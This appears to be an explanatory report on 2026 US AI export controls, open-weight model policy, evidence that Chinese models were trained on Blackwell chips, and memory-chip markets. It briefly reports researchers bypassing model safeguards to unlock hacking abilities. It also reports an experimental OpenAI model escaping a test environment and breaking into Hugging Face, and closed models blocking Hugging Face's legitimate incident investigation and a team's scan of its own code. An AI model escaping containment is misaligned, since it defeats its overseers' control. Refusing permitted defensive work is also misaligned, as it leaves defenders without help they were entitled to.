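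On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter, the same kind of direct notice that had stopped sales of the H20. From then on, the company needed a licence before any foreign person, anywhere in the world, could use its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Mayer Brown (2026) explains that this included Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States.

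The trigger was another American company's warning to senior officials that researchers had found a way around the models' safeguards. This gave users access to the models' full hacking abilities, including finding unknown software flaws and writing code to exploit them. An official told Axios that the model had to stay locked down, perhaps for a few weeks, until the government had strengthened its own defences.

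Anthropic said it could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone. "We believe this is a misunderstanding," the company wrote, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Foreign companies and government offices that relied on the models lost access to them without warning.

The letter's legal basis was uncertain. An essay in the Harvard Law Review discusses whether a company exports anything when a person abroad sends a question to an AI model and gets a reply. The model's weights stay in the data centre, and only text crosses the border. BIS had earlier advised that its rules did not cover rented computing power for the same reason, and it is difficult to see why answering a question should be treated differently.

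The department first let Anthropic release the models to certain trusted partners. It then lifted the controls after the company added more safeguards, according to a video caption in *New Chinese AI chatbot Kimi K3 rivals US leaders in the field* (Zimmermann, 2026). The models had been unavailable for 18 days, according to *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026).

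OpenAI avoided a shutdown by negotiating. Under pressure from the administration, it first released its new GPT-5.6 models only to selected partners, then opened them to the public on 9 July after officials agreed. OpenAI's customers had to wait for the new models but, unlike Anthropic's, did not lose any they were already using. Altman said OpenAI had made many changes during the talks and described a "collaborative back and forth" with Lutnick and Bessent, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI made many changes during talks with US officials* (2026).

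Anthropic still supported government control after the episode. In his November essay, Amodei asked for a law that would let an agency block the release, or even the training, of a dangerous model through a defined process that prevents what he called arbitrary and secretive decisions. He also continued to support the chip controls. This is fairly good evidence of conviction, because Anthropic had just learned how a sudden export restriction can harm the company subject to it.

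Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) argue in *Sovereign by necessity?* that US allies now know Washington can cut off their access to the best American models within days, and that they may need these models to defend themselves against cyberattacks. Few countries can afford to train such models themselves. Among other measures, Woodward and Rogoyski suggest that governments negotiate guarantees of access and keep open-weight models in reserve, since no foreign government can switch off a downloaded model.

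## What do advocates of open-weight models want?

Advocates of open-weight models want developers to be free to publish their models' weights, and everyone else to be free to download them. Many also want more compute for the American companies and universities that train open models. They have no common position on chip exports to China, but the controls affect them anyway, because Chinese companies publish most of the leading open models and many American businesses now use those models. In July 2026, after the Beijing company Moonshot AI introduced its Kimi K3 model, officials in Washington began to discuss restricting such models in the United States.

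### What a developer gives away with the weights

A company that sells access to a closed model keeps the weights in its own data centres, so it can refuse a request or cut off a customer. Once the developer of an open-weight model posts the weights online, anyone can copy, adapt and run them on their own computers, and the developer cannot take them back.

Training a model takes far more chips than running it. Financial Express' *Nvidia's export-restricted chips, China's AI rise* reports an estimate by Unemployment Labs, a nonprofit research group led by the former OpenAI researcher Will DePue, that Moonshot needed thousands of Blackwell chips for two to three months to train Kimi K3. Tom's Hardware's *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3* reports that Moonshot recommends at least 64 of Nvidia's much weaker H20s to run the finished model. K3's 2.8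 trillion parameters would fit on a single hard drive at one byte each. An organisation that could never get the chips to train K3 may therefore have enough to run it.

Publishing weights also helps a developer that is short of chips. Demand for K3 soon exceeded Moonshot's computing capacity, and the company put new subscribers on a waiting list. After it released the weights, other companies began offering the model on their own chips. Moonshot may not earn anything from this, but it gains users it could not have served itself.

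### How the AI Diffusion Rule treated open weights

The AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS never enforced, controlled the weights of closed models but not open ones. According to Mondaq, the new control category, 4E091, covered only models with unpublished weights that were trained with more than 10^26 operations. At full speed, 10,000 H100s would take almost four months to perform 10^26 operations.

The exemption fits US export rules, which generally do not apply to technology and software that anyone can freely obtain. But it would have had odd results, because the rule also covered weights that foreign companies produced abroad on advanced American chips. A Chinese company that trained a large model on Blackwells in Thailand would have needed a US licence to send the weights privately to its engineers in Beijing. It would have needed no licence to post them online, where anyone, including those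 engineers, could have downloaded them.

One argument for this distinction is that a secret model can give one government an advantage, while a published one is available to its rivals too. A licence requirement for publishing would also have affected American companies and universities first, because BIS can punish them more easily than a company in Beijing.

### American open models and the chips to train them

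On 24 July 2026, 25 companies and organisations signed an open letter in defence of open weights. They included Hugging Face, which runs the most widely used website for sharing models, and Reflection AI, an American start-up that builds open models. A longer version, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), has more than 200 signatories. The signatories ask the government to expand access to compute for start-ups and researchers, to invest in shared datasets and testing tools, and to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models.

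Advocates want compute because American open models have fallen behind. The ATOM Project, a campaign for American open models, counted about 20 labs in each country that released good models in 2025, but found that many of the American models were smaller and had more restrictive licences. It calls the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit in Seattle, the leader in open source for its Olmo models, most of which are small. According to Scientific American, OpenAI and Google also publish some models but keep their most capable ones for paid services. Customers would have less reason to pay for a model they could download.

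The signatories did not ask for any change to chip exports, and they would have struggled to agree on one. Nvidia and Microsoft, for example, took opposite sides on Senator Banks's "first claim" bill. But as long as chips are scarce, export policy affects how many are left for American developers. A start-up that trains open models already must compete for chips with much richer companies. Developers who want more compute therefore have a reason to support controls on chips, even if they oppose controls on models.

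Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* argues that the controls became a "catalyst" for China, because fear of losing access to American chips led Chinese companies to produce both excellent open models and better chips of their own. The claim about chips is easier to believe than the claim about models, since the open models that worry Washington were trained largely on American chips. Epoch AI's *What we learned from 1604 Chinese AI job postings* concludes that Chinese developers often use domestic chips to run models but rarely to train large ones.

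### The case against any limit on models

Other advocates object to restrictions on principle. They think governments should punish harmful acts and leave the technology alone. In the words of the Atlantic Council's *Why banning open-source AI is a bad idea*, they should regulate "conduct, not code". The article compares the proposed bans to Washington's alarm over strong encryption in the 1990s and Bitcoin around 2021, neither of which ended in a ban. It also asks what a ban would mean for a Chinese model that an American start-up has improved, or for a version hosted in Europe.

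These advocates' best example is a security incident in July 2026, when an experimental OpenAI model escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face tried to investigate with closed models, but the models' safeguards blocked the work, so it used GLM 5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Zhipu. The AI educator Andrew Ng wrote in The Batch's *Opus Outshines Even Fable, Inside the Hugging Face Hack* that Anthropic's Fable 5 had similarly flagged his team's request for a security scan of the team's own software.

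The incident shows that defenders sometimes need a model that nobody else can switch off or restrict, but not that open models help defenders more than attackers, who can download the same file. Amodei raised this objection in Anthropic's 27 July statement on open weights. He agrees with the letter that open models widen access and strengthen competition, but he worries most about biology, where a capable model might help someone make a dangerous virus quickly while a defence would take years. He wants governments to require safety tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. Defenders who need fewer restrictions could also get special access to closed models, though they would depend on the company that grants it.

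### What Nvidia gains from open models

Jensen Huang, who also defended open models in his Senate testimony, used his first post on X to share the July letter. Nvidia has a clear business reason to support it, because anyone who runs a model needs chips. Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, adds that OpenAI and Anthropic are trying to depend less on Nvidia, partly by building their own chips, so the users of open models could become its main customers. Chinese models help Nvidia too. It earns little in China now, but an American company that runs Kimi on its own servers will probably buy or rent Nvidia chips, as Singh points out.

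Nvidia has an interest in open models only as long as they run well on its hardware. DeepSeek plans to train its next main model, V5, mostly on Huawei's Ascend 950 chips, with a target date of 2027. If V5 also runs best on those chips, that would be the "horrible outcome" Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has warned of.

Other signatories also have something to gain. Microsoft and Google sell access to open models through their cloud services, and the start-up Replit, which builds its products on other companies' models, wants cheaper ones. OpenAI's position is less clear. It signed the longer letter, but The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions* cites a New York Times report that OpenAI and Anthropic were privately lobbying to restrict Chinese open models.

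Anthropic did not sign, and Amodei wrote that it had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". The two accounts may be compatible, since Amodei does want the government to act against companies that use distillation on a large scale, and several of those companies publish open models. A penalty for distillation could restrict Chinese open models without banning open weights.

### DePue's evidence that Chinese developers used Blackwells

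On 12 November 2026 DePue's group published a revised report on open models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group. The group concluded that six of the models, all released since April, show traces of Blackwell chips: DeepSeek-V4-Flash, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Kimi K3, Kimi K3.1-Pro, MiniMax-M3 and Ling-3.1-flash.

The method works because, before training begins, software fills a model's weights with a sequence of numbers that looks random but is determined by a starting value, the seed. The chip divides this work among its processor cores, so the number of cores affects where each number ends up, much as the number of players affects who gets which card when someone deals a deck. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained* lists 132 cores for Hopper chips such as the H100, and 148 or 152 for the two main kinds of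 Blackwell.

Training changes most of these numbers but leaves a few almost untouched. DePue searched about 6 trillion combinations of seeds and chip configurations for any that would reproduce the surviving values, according to Soha's *Phát hiện dấu vết chip NVIDIA Blackwell trong sáu mô hình AI*, a Vietnamese report. He then tested two of the models on real hardware. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a Blackwell B300 reproduced 461 of 469 selected rows of weights, 445 of them exactly, but an H100 could not reproduce them. For Kimi K3, a rented Blackwell system closely matched the 13 rows that had survived.

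DePue's group also tested the method on 24 models whose developers had disclosed their chips, and it was right every time, which makes an accidental match very unlikely. A specially configured AMD chip could in principle leave the same trace, but the group ruled that out for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and considers it very unlikely for the others. DePue says that senior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, whom he has not named, checked the results. As of mid-November, no outside group had repeated all the tests on physical chips.

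The evidence is strong on which chips set the models' starting values and weaker on everything else. A company could in theory have started a model on Blackwells and trained it on other chips, though it is hard to see why. It is also impossible to tell from the weights where the chips were. The Vanguard's *Study Links Six Chinese AI Models to Nvidia Blackwell Chips* quotes the group's caveat that its findings do not establish "whether export controls were violated".

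Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, said that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 in a data centre in Thailand, according to OODA Loop's *Moonshot AI plans larger model despite US chip restrictions*. If so, Moonshot may not have broken any US rule, because it trained K3 before the November rule on renting chips. The group roughly estimates that some of the training clusters cost $200 million to $300 million at about $70,000 a chip, which implies around 3,000 to 4,000 Blackwells. That is about ten times the number a data centre can now rent to Chinese companies without a licence.

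The four companies had not publicly answered the report by mid-November, according to The Vanguard. The Decoder's *Google, OpenAI, and Anthropic are all bracing for Deepseek's next big release* reports that DeepSeek had not replied when Reuters asked about an earlier allegation that it used Blackwells. Moonshot has denied a different accusation that it distilled American models.

Some Chinese developers appear not to use Blackwell chips. The latest models that DePue's group examined from Alibaba, Tencent, Zhipu, Xiaomi and StepFun look consistent with training on Hopper chips, and Meituan says it trained LongCat-2.0 without Nvidia chips. A rule against every Chinese open model would also affect companies whose models show no sign of training on Blackwell chips.

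### Proposals to restrict Chinese open models

In July 2026 the Trump administration considered several restrictions, including banning American companies from using Chinese open models. The New York Times reported that the White House preferred to ban specific models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent supported open-source AI but threatened sanctions and Entity List designations against Chinese companies that steal American technology through distillation, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI quietly signs letter from Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta*. A House bill, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, would direct the government to identify such companies and consider imposing both penalties.

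The two penalties would affect American users differently. The Entity List restricts what Americans may send to a company, so listing Moonshot would not by itself stop anyone from downloading Kimi. Financial sanctions generally forbid Americans to do business with the target, so they would probably end paid subscriptions to Moonshot's own service. It is less clear how they would apply to free downloads of Kimi that another company hosts.

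By late November officials had taken neither step. The Treasury and the White House science office were discussing a milder measure that would require companies to disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models, according to The Straits Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. This would mostly hurt companies with a public reputation to protect, such as Airbnb, whose customer service agent uses Alibaba's Qwen.

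On 20 November the Republican chairmen of two House committees published the results of a seven-month investigation. According to Yeni Safak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*, they want the government to ban Chinese models from federal systems and contract work, and to remove them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. They did not propose a general ban. They also want Washington to build up American alternatives. The House Homeland Security Committee's report (2026) finds that the United States has no open model that competes on price and performance.

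The investigators' own evidence shows that a broad ban would hurt many Americans. In August 2026, 60% of American requests on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to different models, went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. OpenRouter attracts people who shop around, so 60% is probably too high for the whole country, but the figure also leaves out companies that run the models on their own servers. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) reports that American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token, the unit of text by which companies charge.

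Start-ups would probably suffer most. Y Combinator, which funds and advises new companies, and 178 other founders and companies warned in July that a ban would be "a tax on intelligence" that their foreign competitors would not pay. Nearly half the founders in a survey they cited used open-weight models in their products, though that figure includes users of American models. Researchers would lose some of the most capable models whose inner workings they can examine. OpenAI and Anthropic would have fewer cheap competitors.

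Even the narrower ban would be hard to apply. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its Composer 2 model on a version of Kimi. SpaceX, a major federal contractor, has since bought Anysphere. Officials would have to decide whether Composer 2 is a Chinese model, and how much an American company must change a Chinese model before it no longer counts as Chinese. Cisco's *Models Don't Have Passports* argues that a country label only partly describes a model's origins, because developers combine weights, data and training methods from many sources.

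### Can a ban on models make up for diverted chips?

Officials who worry about Chinese open models can base their case on the chip controls. If a Chinese company gets a few thousand Blackwells through smuggling or renting and publishes the model it trains on them, organisations that never had access to the chips can use it, including suppliers to the Chinese army and companies in Russia or Iran. By this argument, each diverted chip does more damage than its share of China's computing power suggests.

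But a ban on American use would not take the model away from any of them. Even Amodei, like the advocates, writes that the most dangerous model may be one that China trains in secret and gives only to its army and security services, and that whether American businesses use Chinese models is irrelevant to this danger. The argument about diverted chips therefore supports controlling chips before training but does little to justify banning models afterwards.

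A ban might still reduce Chinese developers' income, which could slow their next models. The House investigators say these companies have begun to make money from their open models, and a developer at a leading Chinese company told Nikkei Asia that the company worried about American restrictions. The lost income would come from customers who pay the developer directly, since a company that runs a free copy on its own servers may pay it nothing.

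The House chairmen rely more on the danger of dependence. They compare Chinese models to Huawei and ZTE telecom equipment, which American carriers bought because it was cheap and worked, and which Washington later spent billions of dollars to remove. The comparison is only partly convincing because a phone network needs its supplier for repairs and updates, while a company that has downloaded a model can keep using it even if the developer disappears. Switching to another model is also often much less work than replacing radio towers. American companies could still come to depend on the next Chinese model, and a developer that stopped publishing its models could then charge them more.

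The investigators also warn that Chinese models may behave in ways that ordinary tests miss. Uren calls this part of the report "a bit handwavy", since hidden faults are possible in any AI system. DoorDash told the committees that it treats a model's outputs and proposed actions as untrusted. Such precautions reduce the risk, but one missed fault in a power grid or military system could do great harm, so a ban limited to such systems is easier to justify than one that covers a start-up's website.

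Tighter chip controls can also hurt American users of open models by delaying new releases. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* cites a Reuters report that Zhipu has postponed releases because it has less access to advanced chips. Zhipu makes the GLM models, one of which Hugging Face used to investigate the break-in.

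## How do the controls help and hurt memory producers?

China is short of AI chips partly because it is short of memory. Since December 2024 the United States has barred Samsung, SK hynix and Micron from selling HBM, the stacked memory in AI chips, to China. The same three companies make most of the world's ordinary DRAM, which has become scarce and expensive as they use more of their factories to make memory for AI. Samsung and SK hynix are reporting record profits. So are CXMT and YMTC, two Chinese companies that the United States has tried to hold back. CXMT makes DRAM, and YMTC makes NAND flash, the memory that keeps data when the power is off.

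### Why an AI chip needs HBM, and why HBM is hard to make

If a model uses all its weights for every token, the processor has to read all of them from memory each time. With 100 billion weights of one byte each, that is 100 gigabytes per token. An ordinary desktop memory module has 64 data connections, each carrying 8 billion bits a second, so it delivers 64 gigabytes a second and the processor would wait about a second and a half for every token. Nvidia's H200 reads about 4,800 gigabytes a second from its six stacks of HBM, enough for about 48 tokens a second.

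HBM is fast mainly because it has so many data connections. A stack of HBM3E, the type in the H200, has 1,024, and its successor HBM4 has 2,048, according to unwire.hk's *華為將發表客製化 HBM 論文 數據接腳是 HBM4 標準兩倍* (2026). That many wires only work over very short distances, so the stack sits right beside the processor.

To build a stack, a manufacturer makes DRAM chips, grinds them thin, cuts tiny vertical channels through each one and fills them with metal. It then joins the chips, usually 8 or 12 of them, with microscopic bumps of solder. One bad layer can ruin the whole stack, so a small drop in the quality of each layer can greatly reduce the yield, the share of stacks that work. If each layer has a 97% chance of coming out right, the yield for 12-layer stacks is about 69%. At 90% per layer, it is only 28%.

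Even SK hynix, the market leader, has trouble making tall stacks. Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* reports that some of its customers have accepted shorter ones, which SK hynix described as a way to get more finished stacks from the same capacity.

### How AI demand makes laptops more expensive

HBM and ordinary DRAM are made from the same silicon wafers. Micron said in 2024 that HBM3E takes about three times as many wafers as ordinary DRAM for the same number of bits, because its chips are larger and more of them fail. If a factory moves 30 wafers from ordinary DRAM to HBM, it gets only about as many bits of HBM as 10 of those wafers would have produced in ordinary DRAM.

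AI data centres need a lot of ordinary server memory as well. CSIS's *The United States' Accelerating Memory Chip Crunch* cites estimates that data centres will use 50% to 70% of all the memory chips made this year, leaving makers of phones, cars and televisions to bid for the rest. A new memory factory takes years to build, so prices have risen much faster than output. Worldwide DRAM revenue was about $200 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 369% more than a year earlier, while bits sold grew by only about 4% (박, 2026, *中 CXMT, 3분기 D램 점유율 9%…1년 만에 두 배 가까이 성장*).

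The average price reached $1.90 per gigabit, or about $240 for the 16 gigabytes (128 gigabits) of memory in a typical laptop. *The True Cost of Cheap Chips* (Akhter, 2026) reported in August that DRAM prices had roughly quadrupled since the previous autumn, so the same memory might have cost around $60 then. Dell and HP have raised their computer prices, according to The Wire China's *Amid a global memory chip supply crunch, is China the answer* (2026).

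AI companies want more memory than the whole industry can make, and they would even if the US had never imposed export controls. The controls do affect who profits from the shortage.

### Micron's partly protected market

Micron, the only large American maker of DRAM, competes in the US against Chinese companies that face legal obstacles there. Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, notes that Congress used the defence act for fiscal year 2023 to restrict the US government from buying components made by CXMT and YMTC. The Pentagon also has both companies on its 1260H list. Private companies can still buy from them, so Apple's interest in CXMT memory has brought it into conflict with Micron.

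Some lawmakers want to close the rest of the market to memory chips from China. They worry that buying these chips would weaken American and allied suppliers and help Chinese companies pay for better technology, according to Tom's Hardware's *Lawmakers want US government to ban memory chips from China*.

Critics suspected from the start that the memory rules were meant to protect an industry. The October 2022 rules restricted tools for making advanced DRAM and NAND with 128 or more layers, and The China Project's *Memory test* argued that the true motive "must be economic". The suspicion is reasonable for NAND, which stores data but does not feed it to an AI processor during calculations. It is weaker for DRAM, because a company needs good DRAM to make good HBM.

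The controls that protect Micron have also hurt it somewhat. In May 2023 China banned operators of its critical infrastructure from buying Micron's products. China provided only 11% of Micron's revenue at the time, about $3.3 billion a year, and most of the chips left the country again inside computers and phones, so a commentary in the Taipei Times (2023) called the ban "almost meaningless". The US ban on HBM sales to China costs Micron little for now, because it had already sold all the HBM it could make in 2026. YMTC is also suing Micron for patent infringement.

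### The Korean plants in China

Samsung and SK hynix together earned 83% of the world's HBM revenue in the second quarter of 2026, and they can sell all their HBM without China. In the third quarter, SK hynix made an operating profit of 83.3 trillion won ($62 billion), almost 80% of its revenue, and Samsung made 107.4 trillion won, according to The Korea Times' *China's memory makers are catching up. What happens when they do?* The controls also keep the best chipmaking tools from their Chinese rivals, so the two Korean companies benefit from the protection at least as much as Micron does.

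Samsung and SK hynix are vulnerable to the controls because their large factories in China need American equipment, spare parts and maintenance. Samsung makes about 40% of its NAND in Xi'an. SK hynix makes DRAM in Wuxi and NAND in Dalian, at a plant that it bought from Intel and that now supplies its American subsidiary Solidigm.

In 2023 the Commerce Department widened a permission called "validated end-user" status, which effectively let SK hynix bring American tools into its Chinese plants indefinitely. Samsung had the same exemption. In 2025 the department called these permissions a "Biden-era loophole" and revoked them from the end of the year. The companies now apply for licences annually. The Standard's *SK Hynix conditions new US factory on more US chip equipment exports* reports that the 2026 licence for SK hynix's Dalian plant limits how much equipment the company can bring in.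 BIS has said it will license what the plants need to keep running, but does not intend to approve tools for expanding them or upgrading their technology.

What counts as expansion is not always clear. In 2023 SK hynix finished the shell of a second factory at Dalian, then left it mostly empty when memory prices collapsed. It now wants to fill the space with tools and argues that it should be allowed to because the building already exists. The Korea Times' *SK hynix's New York chip plans hit snag over US restrictions* (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, has refused to allow more American tools in to expand or upgrade the plant, though his department has not formally rejected the application.

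SK hynix has some bargaining power because its subsidiary Solidigm may build two NAND factories in Marcy, New York, for about $45 billion, and says it needs the money from Dalian to do so. The administration wants foreign chipmakers to build in the United States, so it has to choose between that investment and its rule against expanding Chinese factories. *US chip strategy can't succeed without South Korea* (Lee, 2026) starts from this dispute to argue that Washington cannot carry out its plans without Korean companies, and the HBM figures support that argument.

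Refusing the Korean companies the tools also helps YMTC, which took 38.5% of the Chinese NAND market in the second quarter of 2026, ahead of Samsung's 33.5%. According to The Straits Times' *Samsung, SK Hynix upgrading China plants to make more advanced chips*, the Korean companies' losses came partly from licensing trouble that kept them from refitting their factories freely. YMTC has been on the Entity List since 2022, so in this market the controls have cost an ally sales and helped a company that Washington considers a threat. BIS can still defend its caution, because a machine is hard to take back once it is in China, and local engineers learn from working with it.

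Samsung and SK hynix are spending more on their Chinese plants through 2027 even though they are less sure of getting Western equipment, according to *Samsung, SK Hynix step up China NAND upgrades* (Wang, 2026). Samsung is converting its Xi'an plant from chips with about 200 layers to chips with 286, and aims to process 40,000 wafers a month of the new type by December 2027. SK hynix wants to go from 192 layers to at least 240 at Dalian. Samsung says its project complies with US rules and adds no capacity, but Reuters could not find out how far Washington had licensed the tools.

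Yearly licences also give Samsung and SK hynix a good reason to try Chinese tools, which American officials cannot withhold. AMEC, a Chinese maker of etching machines, had record orders in the first nine months of 2026, about 60% of them from memory manufacturers. If the two companies became regular customers, Chinese toolmakers would gain experience serving two of the industry's most demanding buyers.

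### Record profits at CXMT and YMTC

CXMT cannot buy the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines that its rivals use to print the finest patterns. Instead, it uses an older kind of machine and splits one pattern into as many as four exposures. That takes longer and leaves more room for error, as 虎嗅网's *长鑫存储宣布第五代DRAM技术平台G5量产，工艺达1c节点级别* (2026) explains, and it makes each bit more expensive. Macquarie, an investment bank, estimates that CXMT gets only about 65% as much memory from a wafer as the industry's leading processes do.

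At 2026 prices this hardly matters. CXMT made a net profit of 132.0 billion yuan ($19.6 billion) in the first nine months of the year, after a loss of 5.3 billion yuan in the same months of 2025. Its cash rose from 52 billion yuan to 285 billion over the same period, according to HeadTopics' *長鑫存儲 第3四半期純利益544億元、AI需要で大幅黒字*. Its July share listing in Shanghai, Asia's largest of the year, raised 66.6 billion yuan, and its ordinary business brought in almost four times as much cash.

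CXMT's share of world DRAM revenue was 9% in the third quarter, up from 5% a year earlier but down from 10% in the second quarter. Samsung had 38%, SK hynix 29% and Micron 21%. Worldwide DRAM revenue grew to 4.7 times its level a year earlier, and CXMT's grew to about seven times, so higher prices explain most of CXMT's growth.

CXMT is using the money to expand. Its three factories can process about 300,000 wafers a month, and three more, in Shanghai, Hefei and Beijing, could raise that above 600,000. Morgan Stanley expects 500,000 by 2028, about 15% of the world total. At CXMT's current efficiency, 600,000 wafers would yield about as much memory as 390,000 wafers at the industry's leaders.

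YMTC is doing well too. In the first quarter it earned 33.4 billion yuan, more than twice its profit for all of 2025, and by the second quarter it ranked third in the world by NAND shipments. It is technically closer to the leaders than CXMT is, and Samsung has licensed YMTC's patents on bonding wafers together. YMTC plans to use about half of its third factory for DRAM.

Both companies have Chinese customers who would buy from them even if foreign memory were better. Beijing tells state-backed users to buy Chinese, and private companies buy some Chinese memory in case Washington cuts off foreign supplies, says Laila Khawaja of the research firm Gavekal Technologies. The export controls created the private companies' motive and strengthened Beijing's. Foreign manufacturers also helped the two companies by moving to AI memory. MERICS's *China is poised to gain as global memory makers pivot*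 warns that Europe's car and industrial companies could come to depend on China for the cheap memory that others no longer want to make.

### How close China is to making its own HBM

In late October 2026, *CXMT to start AI memory production* (Popa, 2026) relayed a Reuters report that CXMT would begin making HBM3E within two months, even though its yield, the share of chips that work, was only 20% to 30%, against about 70% at SK hynix. Morgan Stanley has since estimated that CXMT began mass production in November with a yield of 40%, and expects 50% to 70% by the second quarter of 2027, according to 凤凰网's *国产HBM3e内存终于量产了* (2026). The article also mentions reports that Samsung and SK hynix started with yields of only 10% to 20% in 2024.

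CXMT's prospectus does not list an HBM project, so both figures come from outside sources, which may count failures differently. If the figures are roughly right, the share of CXMT's chips that work could rise from 25% to 50% by mid-2027, doubling its output of working chips without using more wafers. Its HBM would still be slower than foreign HBM. In tests, CXMT's HBM3E performed more like SK hynix's older HBM3, and Samsung and SK hynix are already making HBM4. A Shanghai plant for stacking and packaging HBM, which costs at least 17.1 billion yuan, is due to open around the end of the year.

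Huawei has designed its own HBM and has sold an accelerator card with 112 gigabytes of it since March, but it does not say who makes the memory. In February 2027 it will present a more ambitious design that joins five wafers with direct copper-to-copper bonds and has 4,096 data connections, twice as many as HBM4. Huawei has given no production date for this design.

### Is HBM the tightest limit on Chinese AI chips?

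Rising prices for Chinese AI chips suggest that their makers are short of HBM. Huawei now quotes more than 250,000 yuan (about $37,000) for its coming Ascend 950DT, 20% to 50% more than two months earlier. The price of its older 910C rose from 90,000 yuan at the start of the year to more than 110,000, according to TechCentral.ie's *Prices of Chinese AI chips soar due to shortage of HBM memory*, and its competitor Cambricon expects to charge 20% to 30% more for its next chip. *HBM smuggling* (Stan 2026) reports that Huawei has also told some clients to find their own HBM.

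HBM is scarce everywhere, so higher prices alone do not prove that the controls work. The price gap between China and other countries is much better evidence. Xataka's *China quiere sustituir los chips de NVIDIA con alternativas propias* reports that Chinese chipmakers pay several times as much for HBM as buyers elsewhere because they have to get it through unofficial channels. Their stocks of foreign HBM are shrinking too. Huawei also depends on how many processors Chinese foundries can make for it, but a processor without HBM is of little use for training.

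HBM matters less for running models than for training them. Some chips designed to run models use the kind of memory found in phones, which CXMT makes in large quantities. A Chinese company that mainly wants to run finished models can use these chips to partly avoid the HBM shortage, though with some loss of speed.

The opposite complaint is that the controls and the shortage together are funding a Chinese competitor, CXMT. Most of CXMT's money comes from the shortage, which AI demand created, but the controls brought it more customers. Before December 2024, a Chinese designer of AI chips could buy HBM from Samsung. Now CXMT is the obvious legal supplier, and its customers have reason to be patient even if most of its stacks fail.

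The controls also limit what CXMT can do with its profits. It can afford many EUV machines, but ASML is not allowed to sell it any. So it builds more factories with the tools it can get, which increases its output of ordinary memory faster than it closes the technical gap. BIS has not put CXMT on the Entity List, and it can still buy many of the less advanced American tools. Stricter limits on those tools, such as those in the MATCH Act now before Congress, would slow CXMT more than any loss of income.

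High prices for ordinary memory also give CXMT a reason to neglect HBM. In the third quarter it kept almost 90% of its revenue after production costs, nearly all of it from ordinary memory, while Khawaja thinks it cannot yet make HBM at a profit. Moving wafers to HBM would therefore lose it money unless Beijing or Huawei made up the difference. This incentive may weaken when the memory shortage eases. Goldman Sachs expects that to happen in 2028, partly because of CXMT's own new factories, according to *China's chip rise reshapes ties with South Korea amid competition and interdependence* in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. Once ordinary memory gets cheaper, CXMT will have more to gain from HBM, and it will have had two years to improve its yields.

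## Why do device makers want to buy Chinese memory chips?

Phone and computer makers want Chinese memory because Samsung, SK hynix and Micron cannot fill every order for ordinary DRAM during the shortage. In 2026 HP, Acer and Asus began putting chips from CXMT in some of their laptops, and Apple tested them for iPhones and MacBooks. No US rule forbids these purchases, but Micron, lawmakers from both parties and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick tried to stop Apple. By autumn CXMT had reportedly turned Apple down.

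### Apple's search for a fourth supplier

The contract price that large buyers pay for a common 16-gigabit DDR5 memory chip rose about 450% between October 2025 and September 2026, to about 5.5 times its earlier level, according to TrendForce figures in Observer's *John Ternus’ First Major Stress Test as Apple CEO* (2026).

Tim Cook, then Apple's chief executive, warned in April that memory would increasingly weigh on the company's business, according to The Wire China. In June Apple raised the prices of its Macs and iPads. The cheapest 14-inch MacBook Pro went up by $300 to $1,999. In late July Cook compared the price increases to a "100-year flood" and said it would help to have more than three DRAM suppliers, in remarks that Senator Banks's office (2026) republished.

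By then Apple had been pursuing a fourth supplier for at least two months. In late June the Financial Times reported that Apple had approached the Commerce Department more than a month earlier, seeking a guarantee that the government would not put CXMT on the Entity List (cited in Constantin, *Apple wants US approval to buy chips from CXMT*, 2026). On 8 July the newspaper reported that Apple had begun testing CXMT's DRAM for devices sold in China (cited in Constantin, *Apple starts testing China's CXMT memory chips*, 2026). Apple was also negotiating with YMTC.

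### Standard chips, custom chips and the licence

Apple doesn't need permission to buy from either company. Both are on the 1260H list and YMTC is also on the Entity List, but neither list bars private companies from buying their chips.

The legal difficulty is therefore the technical information Apple gives its supplier. Bloomberg's *Senators Warn Apple not to Buy Memory from Chinese Companies* (2026) explains that anyone who sends controlled items, including blueprints and technical information, to an advanced chip factory in China needs a Commerce Department licence, and that the department refuses most such requests. The requirement covers CXMT because it runs advanced factories, even though the rules do not name the company.

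If Apple orders a standard phone memory chip from CXMT's catalogue, it doesn't have to reveal anything about its own designs. CXMT publishes the specifications, Apple tests some samples and the two agree on a price. If Apple wants a chip with an unusual shape or wiring to fit beside its processor, it has to send CXMT the details, which requires a licence it would probably not get.

Mint reports that using standard parts could force Apple to redesign the inside of its devices, because the company usually adapts components to its own needs. Apple's chief operating officer, Sabih Khan, played this down, telling the Wall Street Journal that "there isn't a lot of customization" in memory, according to The Next Web's *The US told Apple not to buy Chinese memory chips*. If he is right, the licence requirement would hardly hinder Apple.

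Testing is less clear-cut, because when a sample fails, the customer normally tells the manufacturer how and under what conditions, and a detailed enough report could count as controlled technical information.

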